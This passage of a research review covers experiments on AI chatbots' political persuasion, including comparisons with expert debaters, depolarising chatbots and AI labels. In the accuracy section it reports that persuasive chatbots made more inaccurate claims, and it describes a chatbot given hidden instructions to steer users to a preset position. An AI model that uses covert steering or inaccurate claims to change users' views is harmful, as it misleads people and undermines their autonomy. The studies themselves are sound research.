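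AI phone calls also shifted opinions. *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Ethan Busby of Brigham Young University and colleagues, who recruited about 4,300 Americans in May and June 2025. An AI caller discussed either defence spending or government aid to the poor. The researchers balanced Democrats, Republicans and independents across the groups, and randomly gave the caller a male or female voice.

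*Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), in the Russian online newspaper Век, adds that the calls lasted two to three minutes. GPT-4o asked for the person's position and then gave several arguments against it. Participants knew beforehand that they would talk to an AI. On average, they moved towards GPT-4o's side, more on defence than on aid to the poor.

*The Sound of Persuasion* mainly tested whether men's voices are more persuasive than women's. Overall they weren't, although the researchers' summary mentions a penalty for female voices that took positions at odds with gender stereotypes. That finding came from an exploratory subgroup analysis, so it needs another test. The more useful result for the dispute about backfire is that a short spoken counterargument was also persuasive, since every other experiment here used text.

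### How chatbots compare with skilled people

A shift of 10 points is hard to judge without knowing what a good human persuader could do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they matched each participant with a human or an AI, without saying which, to exchange text messages about one of ten British policies, such as keeping the monarchy or allowing more immigration.

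The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to world champion debaters. The debaters chose the ten issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift compared with a non-political chat | Further shift produced by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
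| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

For the coaching, debaters spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI. It also showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and used more facts, but their gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance.

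The AI was also better at winning over opponents. Among people who initially disagreed with the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. The AI kept its lead in most of the demographic and political groups that the researchers examined. This result compares the AI with human persuaders within each of those groups, and doesn't measure how far apart supporters of different parties were before and after the conversations.

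Chen and colleagues similarly compared chatbots with campaign advertising. In their first experiment, in August 2025, a 30- to 60-second video raised the share of people who supported lower college fees for illegal immigrants by 13.5 percentage points. Conversations with four models raised it by an average of 20.3 points. Some of the AI's advantage may come from the format, since a conversation of seven exchanges takes longer than a short video and requires more attention.

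### Why information seems to matter

In the British experiments of 2025, researchers randomly gave the models one of eight persuasion strategies. Telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted opinions by an average of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. *Moral reframing*, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the simple instruction. People who think motivated reasoning dominates would expect appeals to values or identity to work better than facts, on the grounds that partisans can always find reasons to dismiss facts.

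The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Strategies that led to more of these claims tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. The correlation across strategies was 0.77, but with only eight strategies the margin of error was very wide, from 0.09 to 0.99.

The comparison with expert debaters was a more direct test. Debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI averaged 294 words and began replying in less than a second. The researchers limited one version of the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. This version made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less.

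This shows that the AI's lead over those debaters comes from the length or speed of its replies, or from something that depends on them. Information is a good candidate, but the restriction changed length, speed and information together. A longer message also leaves more room to explain and to answer objections, and an instant reply may keep people engaged. To isolate the effect of information, researchers would need to compare messages of equal length that contain different numbers of facts.

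Chen and colleagues gave half of their chatbots the same information instruction that had worked in the British experiments, and it made no overall difference, which counts against a simple version of the explanation. The instruction cut GPT-5's effect nearly in half, from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect was slightly larger with the instruction (20.3 points) than without it (17.4), but that difference is well within the margin of error.

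They also used a model to rate 4,790 conversations on ten features. Greater use of sources, evidence and numbers had no clear relationship with how much a person's opinion changed. Opinions shifted more in conversations where the chatbot suggested an action, such as signing a petition. Nobody randomly assigned these features, so a chatbot may have suggested a petition because the person was already changing their mind.

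The findings can be reconciled if newer models already supply plenty of information without being told to. Telling them to add more could then crowd out other things that help, such as moral arguments, which GPT-5 and the other models used less when given that instruction. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models they tested may respond differently from older ones. They also question the evidence from Lin and colleagues, who found chatbots less persuasive when forbidden to use facts, because such a ban might make a chatbot worse at arguing in general.

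The evidence makes it likely that chatbots persuade people in large part by supplying plenty of relevant material, but it doesn't suggest that more facts will always persuade more people.

### The cost in accuracy

In the 2025 British experiments, 81% of the chatbots' claims were more accurate than not, according to an automated checker that the researchers compared with professional fact-checkers. But accuracy fell when the most persuasive models were told to use information. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the accurate share was 62% with that instruction and 78% with the other instructions. For GPT-4.5, it was 56% compared with 70% in one experiment, and 72% compared with 82% in another.

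The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions. Such a chatbot would move people who initially disagreed by 26.1 points, compared with an average of 15.2. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or nearly seven, would be inaccurate. The average chatbot made 5.6 claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

The inaccurate claims may not be what made the chatbots persuasive. After accounting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no evidence that more inaccurate claims went with more persuasion. They also told one model to make information up, and it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Models that have to produce many supporting facts quickly may make more inaccurate claims because they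 run out of accurate ones.

In the election experiments, Lin and colleagues found that chatbots arguing for candidates on the right made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. A voter who talks to a chatbot from each side may therefore hear less accurate arguments from the one on the right. The 2026 comparison with human experts suggests that accuracy depends on the model. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

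### Why individual changes don't establish backfire

Some people can move away from the chatbot's position even when the average shift is towards it. On the scale Argyle and colleagues used, a person could move at most 2 points towards the chatbot's position. The actual changes ranged from 1.33 points towards it to 1 point away, but a move away is not necessarily a case of backfire.

But people's answers change even when nobody argues with them. Velez and Liu's participants often gave a different answer a week later on issues they didn't care much about. People may misread a question, or may never have settled on an exact number. If their second answer is slightly stronger, the argument appears to have hardened their view.

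Before-and-after figures can't show whether a chatbot's arguments backfire unless there is a comparison group. Suppose 150 of 1,000 people become more extreme after arguing with a chatbot about defence spending. If 200 of another 1,000 become more extreme after chatting about board games, the arguments made this shift less common, but if only 50 do, the arguments made it more common.

Starting scores can mislead too. Someone whose view is usually about 80 might answer 70 the first time and 80 the next, which looks like a 10-point hardening. A group selected for moderate starting scores will include many such people, so it will seem to harden even without any argument. People with extreme starting scores will seem to soften for the same reason.

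A comparison group solves these problems for averages but not for individuals, because nobody can observe how the same person would have answered without the conversation. If half the participants softened by 5 points and half hardened by 5, the average effect would be zero and the experiment would miss the backfire. The best way to look for backfire is to predict which people will harden, or which kind of argument will harden them, and then compare randomly assigned groups of those people.

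Differences between kinds of argument also need careful interpretation. In the British experiments, moral reframing was less persuasive than the simple instruction, but it still moved people towards the chatbot's position. Chen and colleagues found that chatbots which spent more time challenging or rebutting people achieved smaller changes. Rebuttal might put people off, but it is at least as likely that the chatbots had more to rebut when a person was already resisting.

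### What happens to the gap between parties

These experiments suggest that civil counterarguments are unlikely to backfire widely, but most weren't designed to measure polarisation. They report how far people moved towards one position. Whether Democrats and Republicans end up closer together depends on who hears which argument.

The results of the American election experiment imply that if every likely Trump voter talked only to the pro-Harris chatbot and every likely Harris voter only to the pro-Trump one, the two groups' ratings of the candidates would move about 6 points closer in total. Real campaigns would also send chatbots to their own supporters, and those conversations could cancel some of the effect.

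Most of these studies also don't group people by party. Chen and colleagues found that supporters and opponents of a higher minimum wage moved towards each other, but some Republicans support a higher minimum wage and some Democrats don't. If a Republican who supports the increase accepts arguments against it, the two sides of the issue move closer together while the parties move further apart.

Many chatbots in these experiments also argued without saying which party they supported. Coppock found that arguments persuade across party lines mainly when the source doesn't strongly signal its group, and Argyle and colleagues deliberately left such signals out. In the election experiments, the chatbot's side was obvious. Opponents still shifted toward it, but much less in the United States than in Canada or Poland. Nobody varied the party separately from the argument, so these results can't show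 how much a party cue helps or hinders persuasion.

Finally, the participants were paid to have these conversations, and people rarely sit through 14 minutes of political argument otherwise. Velez and colleagues' eight-week study of basic income found a far smaller effect, which suggests that much of the effect can be lost in ordinary use. Even in a survey, a chatbot told to win an argument may not be the best way to bring people's views closer together, and other researchers have instead told chatbots to move people towards the midpoint.

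## December 2024 to 2026: chatbots built to reduce polarisation

Four research projects have tested chatbots designed to make people less polarised. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) instructed a chatbot to talk people into a middle position. In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) had chatbots argue against each person's most extreme view and varied how the chatbots spoke. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had people argue with a chatbot for or against their own view. In *Beyond argumentation*, José Ramón Enríquez (2025) tested a chatbot that asked people to spell out their own reasons and offered no counterargument.

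| Study | Instruction to the chatbot | Comparison | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walter, experiment 1 | Persuade people that current policy is best | A chatbot that validates people's views | After 29 days |
| Walter, experiment 2 | Move people towards "in between" | Paid human persuaders, or a text | None |
| Hruschka and Appel | Oppose the person's most extreme view, bluntly or receptively | A chat about firefighters | None |
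| Zhu and colleagues | Take the side opposite to the one the person has to argue | An essay written alone | Second session after 14 days |
| *Beyond argumentation* | Ask people for their supporting reasons | Writing alone, or AI help with emotions or grammar | After one month |

### Talking people into the middle

Johannes Walter, an economist at the ZEW research institute in Mannheim, ran the first experiment in December 2024 with 811 Americans. They chose between seven policies for the next administration, from stopping all support for Ukraine (1) to doing whatever it took to help Ukraine win (7). Walter treated option 4, keeping support at its current level, as the unpolarised answer. He excluded everyone who chose it at the start, since the chatbot could not have made them less polarised.

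Participants then had six minutes to chat with GPT-4o. In one group, hidden instructions told the model to lead the person to option 4, or at least from 7 to 6 or from 1 to 2 if they resisted. The model had to say openly that it thought the moderate position was best. It also had two lists of fact-checked arguments, one for each direction. The figures in them may all be correct, but the lists presented the cost of aid as small to people who wanted less (only about 0.35% of American GDP) and as large to people who wanted more (about $175 billion already provided by the United States). The list for people who wanted more aid also included the argument that Ukraine might have to give up some territory for peace.

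The other group talked to a chatbot that Walter calls neutral, which discussed Ukraine without trying to change their minds. Afterwards everyone described a favourite holiday, as a distraction, then chose a policy again.

| | Depolarising chatbot | Comparison chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Moved closer to the midpoint | 32.8% | 9.1% |
| Moved further from it | 4.6% | 6.7% |
| Gap between liberals and conservatives before | 1.86 points | 1.80 points |
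| Gap between liberals and conservatives after | 1.58 points | 1.84 points |

Liberals and conservatives both moved towards the midpoint after talking to the depolarising chatbot. The liberal average fell from 4.70 to 4.53, and the conservative average rose from 2.84 to 2.95. People's average distance from the midpoint fell by 0.39 points (about 0.42 SD) more than in the comparison group.

Walter describes this as a reduction of about 20 percentage points, but it appears to be a relative fall, since 0.39 points is about a fifth of the starting distance if people began roughly 2 points from the middle. Of the people who talked to the depolarising chatbot, 62% did not change their answer.

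The follow-up took place an average of 29 days later. Walter sent the invitation from a different account, changed the look of the survey and added unrelated questions so that people would not connect it with the chat. About 70% of the participants returned, and the difference between the groups was still significant. Those who returned had responded to the original chat much as the full sample had, so selective dropout probably doesn't explain the result.

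The chatbot had less effect on participants' feelings. It had no detectable effect on warmth towards people with very different views on Ukraine, or on the belief that those people shared the participant's moral values. After the chat, the depolarising group reported understanding such people better than the comparison group did. But it had also scored higher before the chat (70.2 compared with 67.8 out of 100), so some of the difference may have been there from the start.

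In August 2025 Walter tested whether a chatbot was better than other ways of delivering the same arguments. The 838 participants rated how far they agreed that the United States should reduce the number of immigrants it admits each year, again on a seven-point scale. The study again excluded anyone who began in the middle. One group chatted with GPT-4o. Another chatted with a participant from the opposite side, who had a list of arguments and would earn $1 for moving their partner towards "in between". A third group read the list as plain text.

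| | Change in distance from the midpoint |
|---|---|
| AI chat | −0.14 points |
| Human chat | −0.10 (not significant) |
| Text | −0.24 |

Walter summarises these as reductions of roughly 10 percentage points each, with no significant difference between them. That figure is heavily rounded. If people began about 1.9 points from the midpoint, as the human persuaders did, the reductions are about 8% for the AI, 5% for the humans and 13% for the text.

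The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the three worked equally well either. After adjustment for people's starting positions and other characteristics, the text group ended about 0.13 points closer to the middle than either chat group, a difference that only just reached significance. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that conversation worked better than the written arguments. This conflicts with the British experiments, in which a conversation moved opinions 41% more than a 200-word message. The conflict may be because Walter's text contained all ten arguments, five for each side, while a typical AI conversation used four of them.

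The AI chat appeared to improve feelings towards opponents more than the human chat did. It raised agreement that opponents share one's moral values by 2.9 points out of 100, while the human chat lowered it by 2.6, although that fall could be due to chance. However, people who knew they were about to meet a human opponent gave unusually generous answers beforehand, rating opponents at 57 degrees on the thermometer, compared with 48 in the other groups. The later fall may partly reflect this initial goodwill wearing off. When participants could share a dollar with someone from the other side, they gave 20 to 25 cents on average in every group.

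### How far the design could inflate these effects

Walter wanted both groups in the Ukraine experiment to think about the topic for the same amount of time, so that only the persuasion differed. But the comparison chatbot was not neutral, because it was instructed to make people "feel validated in their opinions" and more confident in them, and to avoid raising any doubt.

The validating chatbot could make the depolarising one look more effective than it is by hardening people's views. There is little sign of that, because the gap between liberals and conservatives grew by only 0.04 points in the comparison group, about an eighth of the 0.32-point difference between the groups. It is harder to rule out that the validating chatbot kept some people from moderating who would have done so after an ordinary discussion. If it halved their number, 18% would have moved towards the middle after an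 ordinary discussion, instead of the 9% who did so with the validating chatbot. The depolarising chatbot, at 33%, would still be well ahead, but its advantage would shrink from about 24 percentage points to 15.

The validation is a bigger problem for a secondary result. People were less certain of their views after the depolarising chat than after the comparison chat. Since the comparison chatbot had instructions to build confidence, the depolarising chat may have lowered certainty or the comparison chat may have raised it.

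The choice of midpoint affects the meaning of the result more than its size. In an earlier version of the paper, Walter concedes that treating current policy as the unpolarised position is debatable, but defends the choice by arguing that people tend to prefer the status quo and that current policy was the most popular answer. But current policy can change. If Congress doubled aid to Ukraine, a person who still wanted the old amount would be counted as polarised instead of moderate.

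Someone who wants immigration to stay exactly as it is should disagree that the country ought to reduce it, so Walter's scale counts this person as polarised on the immigration question.

The chatbot told people that option 4 was best, and some may have picked it afterwards to be agreeable, which would also inflate the effect. Walter replies that such demand effects average about 0.13 SD in economic experiments, far below the 0.42 SD found here. But few experiments state the desired answer so plainly, so demand effects may have been larger in this one. The disguised follow-up is a better defence against this objection.

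More seriously, the immigration experiment had no group that went without the arguments, so its three reductions are only changes between participants' first and second answers. Because Walter excluded everyone in the middle, some of the remaining participants would probably have given more moderate answers the second time even without the arguments.

The human persuaders give a rough idea of how large the drift could be. Nobody had been told to persuade them, yet their own distance from the midpoint fell by 0.12 points, almost as much as the 0.14 points for people who talked to the AI. They had read the arguments and heard from an opponent, so their change isn't a pure measure of drift, but drift could still account for much of the change in the AI group. The comparison between formats is more reliable, since drift should affect all three groups alike.

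### Blunt and receptive counterarguments

Hruschka and Appel, psychologists at the University of Würzburg, used a friendly chat about firefighters as a cleaner comparison. They ran two experiments in early 2025, one with 508 supporters of the two main American parties and one with 527 people who roughly matched the national population. Participants gave their positions on Ukraine, the budget deficit, guns and energy, each on an 11-point scale. GPT-4o-mini then argued against whichever position was furthest from the midpoint. Participants had to send at least six messages and knew they were talking to an AI. The chatbot had no party label, a cue that later experiments added.

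The researchers varied how the chatbot presented its counterarguments. One version used *conversational receptiveness*, wording that signals openness to the other person's view. It hedged its claims, acknowledged what the person had said and avoided flat contradiction. In the main version of this treatment, it also ended each message with *active listening*, such as a question about the person's view. A blunt version was firm and direct, and avoided receptive phrases.

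In an invented example, a participant wants background checks for every gun sale:

- A blunt reply might be: "That won't work. Criminals buy guns illegally, so checks only burden law-abiding people."
- A receptive reply with active listening might be: "I understand that you want to prevent shootings, and checks may stop some of them. But people who buy guns illegally could avoid them. How do you think the law should deal with those sales?"
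- The firefighter chatbot would ask about the person's experiences with firefighters and leave guns out of it.

The first two replies contain the same objection to background checks. The second also shows that the speaker has understood the person's aim.

In the pooled data from both experiments, the blunt chatbot made positions less extreme by 0.28 SD compared with the firefighter chat. The table gives the results for the receptive chatbot with active listening.

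| Outcome | Compared with the firefighter chat | Compared with the blunt chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Less extreme position | 0.27 SD | No clear difference |
| More warmth towards people who disagree | 0.23 SD | 0.55 SD |
| Better opinion of their character | 0.31 SD | 0.31 SD |

Subtracting the columns suggests that the blunt chatbot left people about 0.3 SD colder towards their opponents than a chat about firefighters did. So a counterargument can moderate someone's position while worsening their feelings towards opponents. Hruschka and Appel warn that unreceptive chatbots could increase polarisation for this reason. The blunt chatbot was still milder than the personal attacks that hardened some attitudes in Velez and Liu's experiments.

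This is probably because positions and feelings respond to different parts of the conversation. Both chatbots gave people reasons to doubt an extreme view, and those reasons worked about equally well in either tone. Feelings towards opponents depend more on what it is like to argue with one. Hruschka and Appel draw on a theory that people apply social habits learned with humans to machines that use language. If a chatbot disagrees considerately, people may come to expect more consideration from humans who disagree.

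Some of the other results fit this account. People wrote more receptively when the chatbot did, by 0.61 SD compared with the blunt version. They were also more willing to talk to a human who disagreed with them, by 0.29 SD. In the second experiment, people who felt more mutual warmth with the chatbot tended to think better of their opponents' character, but warmth wasn't randomly assigned, so it may not be the cause. When participants later replied to another person's opinion on a different topic, the groups were equally receptive.

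It is less clear which part of the receptive style matters. In the first experiment, a receptive chatbot without active listening left people warmer than the blunt chatbot did (by 0.55 SD), but no warmer than the firefighter chat did. Polite wording alone may therefore only prevent the damage, and active listening may be needed for a gain. Hruschka and Appel did not test this further, because they dropped this version from the second experiment to give the other groups more participants.

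The effect on positions also depends on combining the experiments. In the first, the four groups did not differ significantly in how far their positions moderated. The study measured all outcomes straight after the chat, so it can't show whether the warmer feelings lasted. The thermometer asked only about people who disagree on the chosen issue, so it does not fully measure affective polarisation.

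In the second experiment, positions moved an average of 0.63 points closer to the midpoint across all groups. An effect of about 0.27 SD is roughly 0.3 points on this scale, so people who had discussed only firefighters must have moved around 0.4 points. The researchers had picked each person's most extreme answer, which makes a milder second answer especially likely. Without the firefighter group, they would have estimated the chatbot's effect at about twice its actual size.

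### Arguing for or against one's own view

Earlier studies found that classroom debates can reduce polarisation when students have to defend a position they reject. Zhu and colleagues expected the same exercise to work well with a chatbot. They recruited 527 Democrats and Republicans and told them the task was to collect AI training data, so that participants wouldn't guess the study's purpose.

Participants imagined themselves at a party with an outspoken acquaintance, played by GPT-5.1. The chatbot stated a position on an issue such as postal voting or oil drilling, and the participant had to argue against it. Random assignment decided which position that was:

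- People who argued for their own view heard counterarguments from the chatbot.
- People who argued against their own view heard the chatbot defend what they already believed.

In each case the chatbot was either an adversarial debater or a collaborative partner looking for common ground. Another 58 people wrote an essay alone instead, again either for or against their own view. Everyone who passed the quality checks could return after 14 days for the same task on a new issue, and 350 did.

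Arguing for one's own view had the larger immediate effect. People who did so moved 0.20 SD further towards the other side of the issue than people who argued against their own view, and the gap between their ratings of their own group and the opposing one shrank by 0.21 SD more. This reverses the classroom pattern. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people playing devil's advocate lost interest in the other side's case when a knowledgeable chatbot kept giving them good arguments for their own. About 17% of the devil's advocates never argued against their own view, which may also have weakened the exercise.

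Among people defending their own view, those who argued with the chatbot changed their position 0.43 SD more than those who wrote an essay alone. The chatbot's advantage in feelings was 0.33 SD and narrowly missed significance. Among people arguing against their own view, the chatbot had no advantage on either measure, and those who argued with it were 0.53 SD less able to see the other side's perspective than the essay writers. Because the essay writers had no opponent, the comparison can't separate the effect of an AI from the effect of having any opponent. The essay groups were also very small.

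The study found no evidence that the immediate improvement in feelings lasted. When people who had defended their own view returned two weeks later, the gap between their ratings of the two groups had widened again. But the second session asked only about people who disagreed on the new issue, so participants may still have felt warmer towards opponents on the first one.

Among people who had argued against their own views, general perspective-taking rose slightly between the two sessions (by 0.17 SD), although it did not change significantly during either one. This could be a *sleeper effect*, in which a message starts to work only after people have forgotten why they discounted it. Participants may have forgotten the chatbot's arguments sooner than their own. The explanation is speculative. Zhu and colleagues had not preregistered the analysis, a third of the participants had dropped out,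 and only ten essay writers were left for comparison.

The chatbot's tone made no significant difference to people who defended their own view, unlike in Hruschka and Appel's experiments. The adversarial chatbot may have been too mild to offend anyone, since it opened with phrases such as "No offense, but...". Among people arguing against their own view, the collaborative chatbot improved feelings by 0.26 SD more than the adversarial one.

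### Whether disagreement is necessary

In the comparisons so far, people's views became more moderate when they met arguments from the other side. *Socratic dialogue* tests whether those arguments have to come from somebody else. In *Beyond argumentation*, a chatbot prompts people to give the reasons for their position, without adding outside information or arguing back. Enríquez ran two preregistered experiments with 5,000 participants in total on an online platform built for public deliberation. The city government of Washington, D.C. began using the platform in its proceedings in July 2025, according to The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025).

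In the first experiment, on gun restrictions based on mental health, Socratic dialogue moderated extreme positions more than reflective writing, an AI that helped people regulate their emotions, or an AI that corrected their grammar. The second experiment covered abortion, handguns and voter ID, and compared Socratic dialogue only with grammar correction. People with extreme positions again became more moderate. They also gave more money across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments, and these actions are better evidence than answers to a survey question.

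People in the grammar group also wrote about the issue with help from an AI, so neither the topic nor the technology explains the difference. Time to think doesn't seem to explain it either, because the reflective writing group had that too. Something in the questioning therefore seems to have caused the difference.

People may have moderated their views because they found their reasons weaker than they had assumed, or because the questions helped them make better arguments. The text of the conversations does not support either explanation very directly. According to *Beyond argumentation*, moderation was associated with more consideration of alternative perspectives, but not with higher-quality arguments. Questions can still expose people to disagreement by leading them to think of counterarguments themselves. For example, someone who supports a voter ID law and has to explain why it is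 fair may start thinking about citizens who have no ID.

There is also evidence that asking for reasons can have the opposite effect. In Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions*, an AI interviewer asked people to justify their survey answers. When they answered again later, their views had become more polarised, by 0.064 on immigration and 0.045 on tariffs. These changes are small, but they count against a simple theory that explaining one's views moderates them. People may defend an answer when asked to justify it, but examine it when a Socratic chatbot questions them.

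*Beyond argumentation* also found that the effect was largest on abortion, the issue on which Democrats and Republicans had initially agreed most. The effect was concentrated among people who were unsure of their position, easily swayed by party leaders or rarely in contact with the other party. Results after a month were mixed, and views on other issues hardly changed. Socratic questions may mainly help people with less settled opinions, whereas the counterarguments in Hruschka and Appel's study worked against each person's most extreme position.

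A chatbot can therefore moderate people's positions by disagreeing with them, though this is probably not the only way. No study has yet randomly assigned people to a Socratic chatbot, a receptive chatbot that offers counterarguments, or a neutral chat on the same issue. Such a study would show how much the counterarguments add.

### Whether moderation is the right goal

In all these projects, movement towards the middle or the other side counts as a success. That movement may not be a success if the question has a correct answer. Suppose a vaccine is safe, and a parent who was sure of this becomes unsure after talking to a chatbot. The parent's opinion is now less extreme but also less accurate.

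Walter accepts this for factual questions. A chatbot that argues against conspiracy theories can appeal to scientific evidence, but aid to Ukraine is partly a question of values, on which there is no scientific consensus. Walter defends the midpoint on practical grounds, arguing that most people agree less polarisation would be good but disagree about where opinion should settle, and that the centre of the scale is a natural neutral point. But the centre depends on how a researcher words the options, so even if the midpoint can't be proved wrong on questions of value, there is no special reason to think it is right.

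The objection is stronger where rights are at stake. Suppose one group demands the vote and another wants to deny it to them. A compromise might let half of the first group vote. If a chatbot moved both sides to that position, the first group would give up part of a basic right, while the second would give up only part of a preference. Hruschka and Appel, citing the communication scholars Daniel Kreiss and Shannon McGregor, note that polarisation can increase because a marginalised group is demanding equal power. They see no value in depolarising a debate when one side holds racist, sexist or homophobic positions, and worry that a chatbot could make such views seem reasonable.

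They propose using depolarising chatbots only for disagreements that belong in ordinary democratic politics, such as the budget. This helps with the clearest cases, but someone still has to decide which other disagreements qualify. Their list of acceptable topics includes Ukraine, although Walter's chatbot had an argument for moderation under which Ukrainians would lose territory. Abortion, where Socratic dialogue had its largest effect, is even harder to classify. One side sees a woman's right to decide and the other a right to life, and neither would regard a halfway position as obviously better.

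Supporters of depolarisation can answer that the midpoint doesn't have to be correct. Legislatures need compromises, and people who see some merit in the other side may accept one more easily. There is little evidence for these wider benefits. Socratic dialogue increased donations across party lines, but Walter found no effect on how much money people shared with opponents. In Zhu and colleagues' study, people who defended their own view against the chatbot ended up 0.35 SD lower in support for democratic norms than the corresponding essay writers. Many had started at the top of that scale, so their scores could fall more easily than rise.

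Another answer is to judge a chatbot by how it influences people instead of by the views they end up with. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, argue that AI should inform people's choices without pressing them towards particular conclusions. Walter's chatbot does badly by this standard. It was open about its opinion, but it was instructed to continue until the person accepted a position chosen in advance. The Socratic chatbot does better. Its users felt as much in control as people in the other groups, according to *Beyond argumentation*. This is only partly reassuring, because people can misjudge what influenced them. Cohen's students, for example, believed they were judging a welfare policy on its details when they were mostly following their party.

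The developers of DeliberationBench, a test of how AI models influence opinions, propose a third standard in Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* They argue that a model's influence should resemble that of a *deliberative poll*, in which researchers survey a representative group of citizens before and after a structured discussion with trained facilitators. The opinions people reach this way serve as the benchmark, whether or not they are near the middle.

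In the study, 4,088 Americans discussed 65 policy proposals with six leading models. Their opinions tended to shift in the same direction as participants' opinions had in deliberative polls on the same proposals. Matching deliberative polls doesn't require the parties to end up closer together, so a chatbot could meet this standard without reducing polarisation. Anyone who prefers this standard to the midpoint has to believe that citizens in a well-run discussion usually change their minds for good reasons.

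## 2025 to 2026: users who think the chatbot favours the other party

Most participants in the experiments so far knew they were talking to a machine. Few had a reason to connect it with a party, but that may change. President Trump has often called AI "woke", and political donations by AI companies and their executives have led some left-wing organisers to start a "QuitGPT" movement, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026). Users who think a chatbot favours the other party might reject its arguments, however good they are. Researchers can test this by changing what people believe about the source while keeping the text, or the chatbot's instructions, the same.

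### Whether people resist an AI less than a person

*Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 2,116 people. In each experiment, everyone read the same argument against their own view. Some believed an AI had written it, and others believed it came from a person or group. The first two experiments were about universal healthcare, and participants rated how biased, informative and intent on persuasion the source seemed.

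| | ChatGPT compared with another participant | ChatGPT compared with an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | 4.14 v 4.64 | 4.21 v 5.06 |
| Informative | 6.16 v 5.30 | 6.35 v 5.82 |
| Intent on persuading | 5.17 v 5.59 | 5.26 v 6.54 |

ChatGPT did better on all three ratings, even against an expert. Tormala's explanation is that we assume a human opponent is uninformed, biased and trying to win, so we stop listening (Walsh, 2025, *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*). People make fewer of these assumptions about an AI.

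The third experiment used an argument about vaccination. People were more receptive to it and more willing to share it if they believed it came from the chatbot Bard rather than a social media influencer. In the fourth experiment, on gun control, participants rated the opposing group at 40.5 degrees on the feeling thermometer if the source was Google's AI model PaLM 2, and at 36.0 if it was an advocacy group.

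However, influencers and advocacy groups are easy to distrust, so these comparisons favour the AI. The 4.5-degree difference could come from the advocacy group making people colder rather than the AI making them warmer. People can also be open to an argument without accepting it, and Lu and colleagues describe their evidence on attitude change as preliminary.

People may also behave differently when talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model argued against participants' views on everyday questions, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who knew they were talking to an AI used fewer words such as "but" and "however", gave fewer reasons for their own position, and changed their minds more.

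Tomaino thinks this happens because people enjoy changing someone's mind and see no chance of doing so with a machine. Many participants in pilot studies thought an AI's position was fixed in advance. Arguing back makes people think of more reasons for what they already believe, so people who don't bother to argue are easier to persuade.

Three further results support this explanation. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that it could be persuaded, when they asked participants to persuade their partner, and when participants received a single message and could not reply. Tomaino gives no effect sizes, though, and few people care about exercise times as much as they care about politics.

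Political debates show a hint of the same pattern. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people who thought they had debated an AI had 37% higher odds of moving towards their opponent than people who thought they had debated a human (margin of error 3% to 83%). Participants guessed whether their opponent was an AI or a human after the debate, so how persuasive they found the debate may have affected their guess.

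### Whether an AI label changes persuasion

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, did not find that labelling a text as AI-generated made it more or less persuasive. If people resist an AI less, the label should make a text more persuasive, while many supporters of mandatory labels hope it will make readers more critical. In 2024 the researchers showed 1,601 Americans an AI-generated message about one of four policies, such as paying salaries to college athletes. They attributed the message to an expert AI model, to a human policy expert, or to no one.

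The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The shift was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could easily be chance. It was almost the same with the AI label as with no label, and the margin of error rules out a difference of more than about 2 points in either direction. Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it, so the labels' lack of effect can't be explained by people ignoring them.

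Gallegos and colleagues chose topics that aren't very divisive, so few readers had a position to defend. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* that only 20% of the participants supported the Republicans, compared with 49% who supported the Democrats. Readers also couldn't reply, a condition under which Tomaino found a smaller AI advantage. The result is good evidence that a plain AI label does little to reduce the persuasiveness of a written message on a less divisive issue, but it is weaker evidence about heated conversations.

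Evidence from conversations is mixed on whether chatbots are less persuasive when people think they are talking to an AI. In an experiment by Boissin and colleagues, chatbots reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about as much whether people thought they were talking to an AI or to a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, expected an AI label to increase the reduction in belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories, but found the opposite. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 13.8 points out of 100 when people thought they were talking to a human, and by 7.9 when they knew it was an AI.

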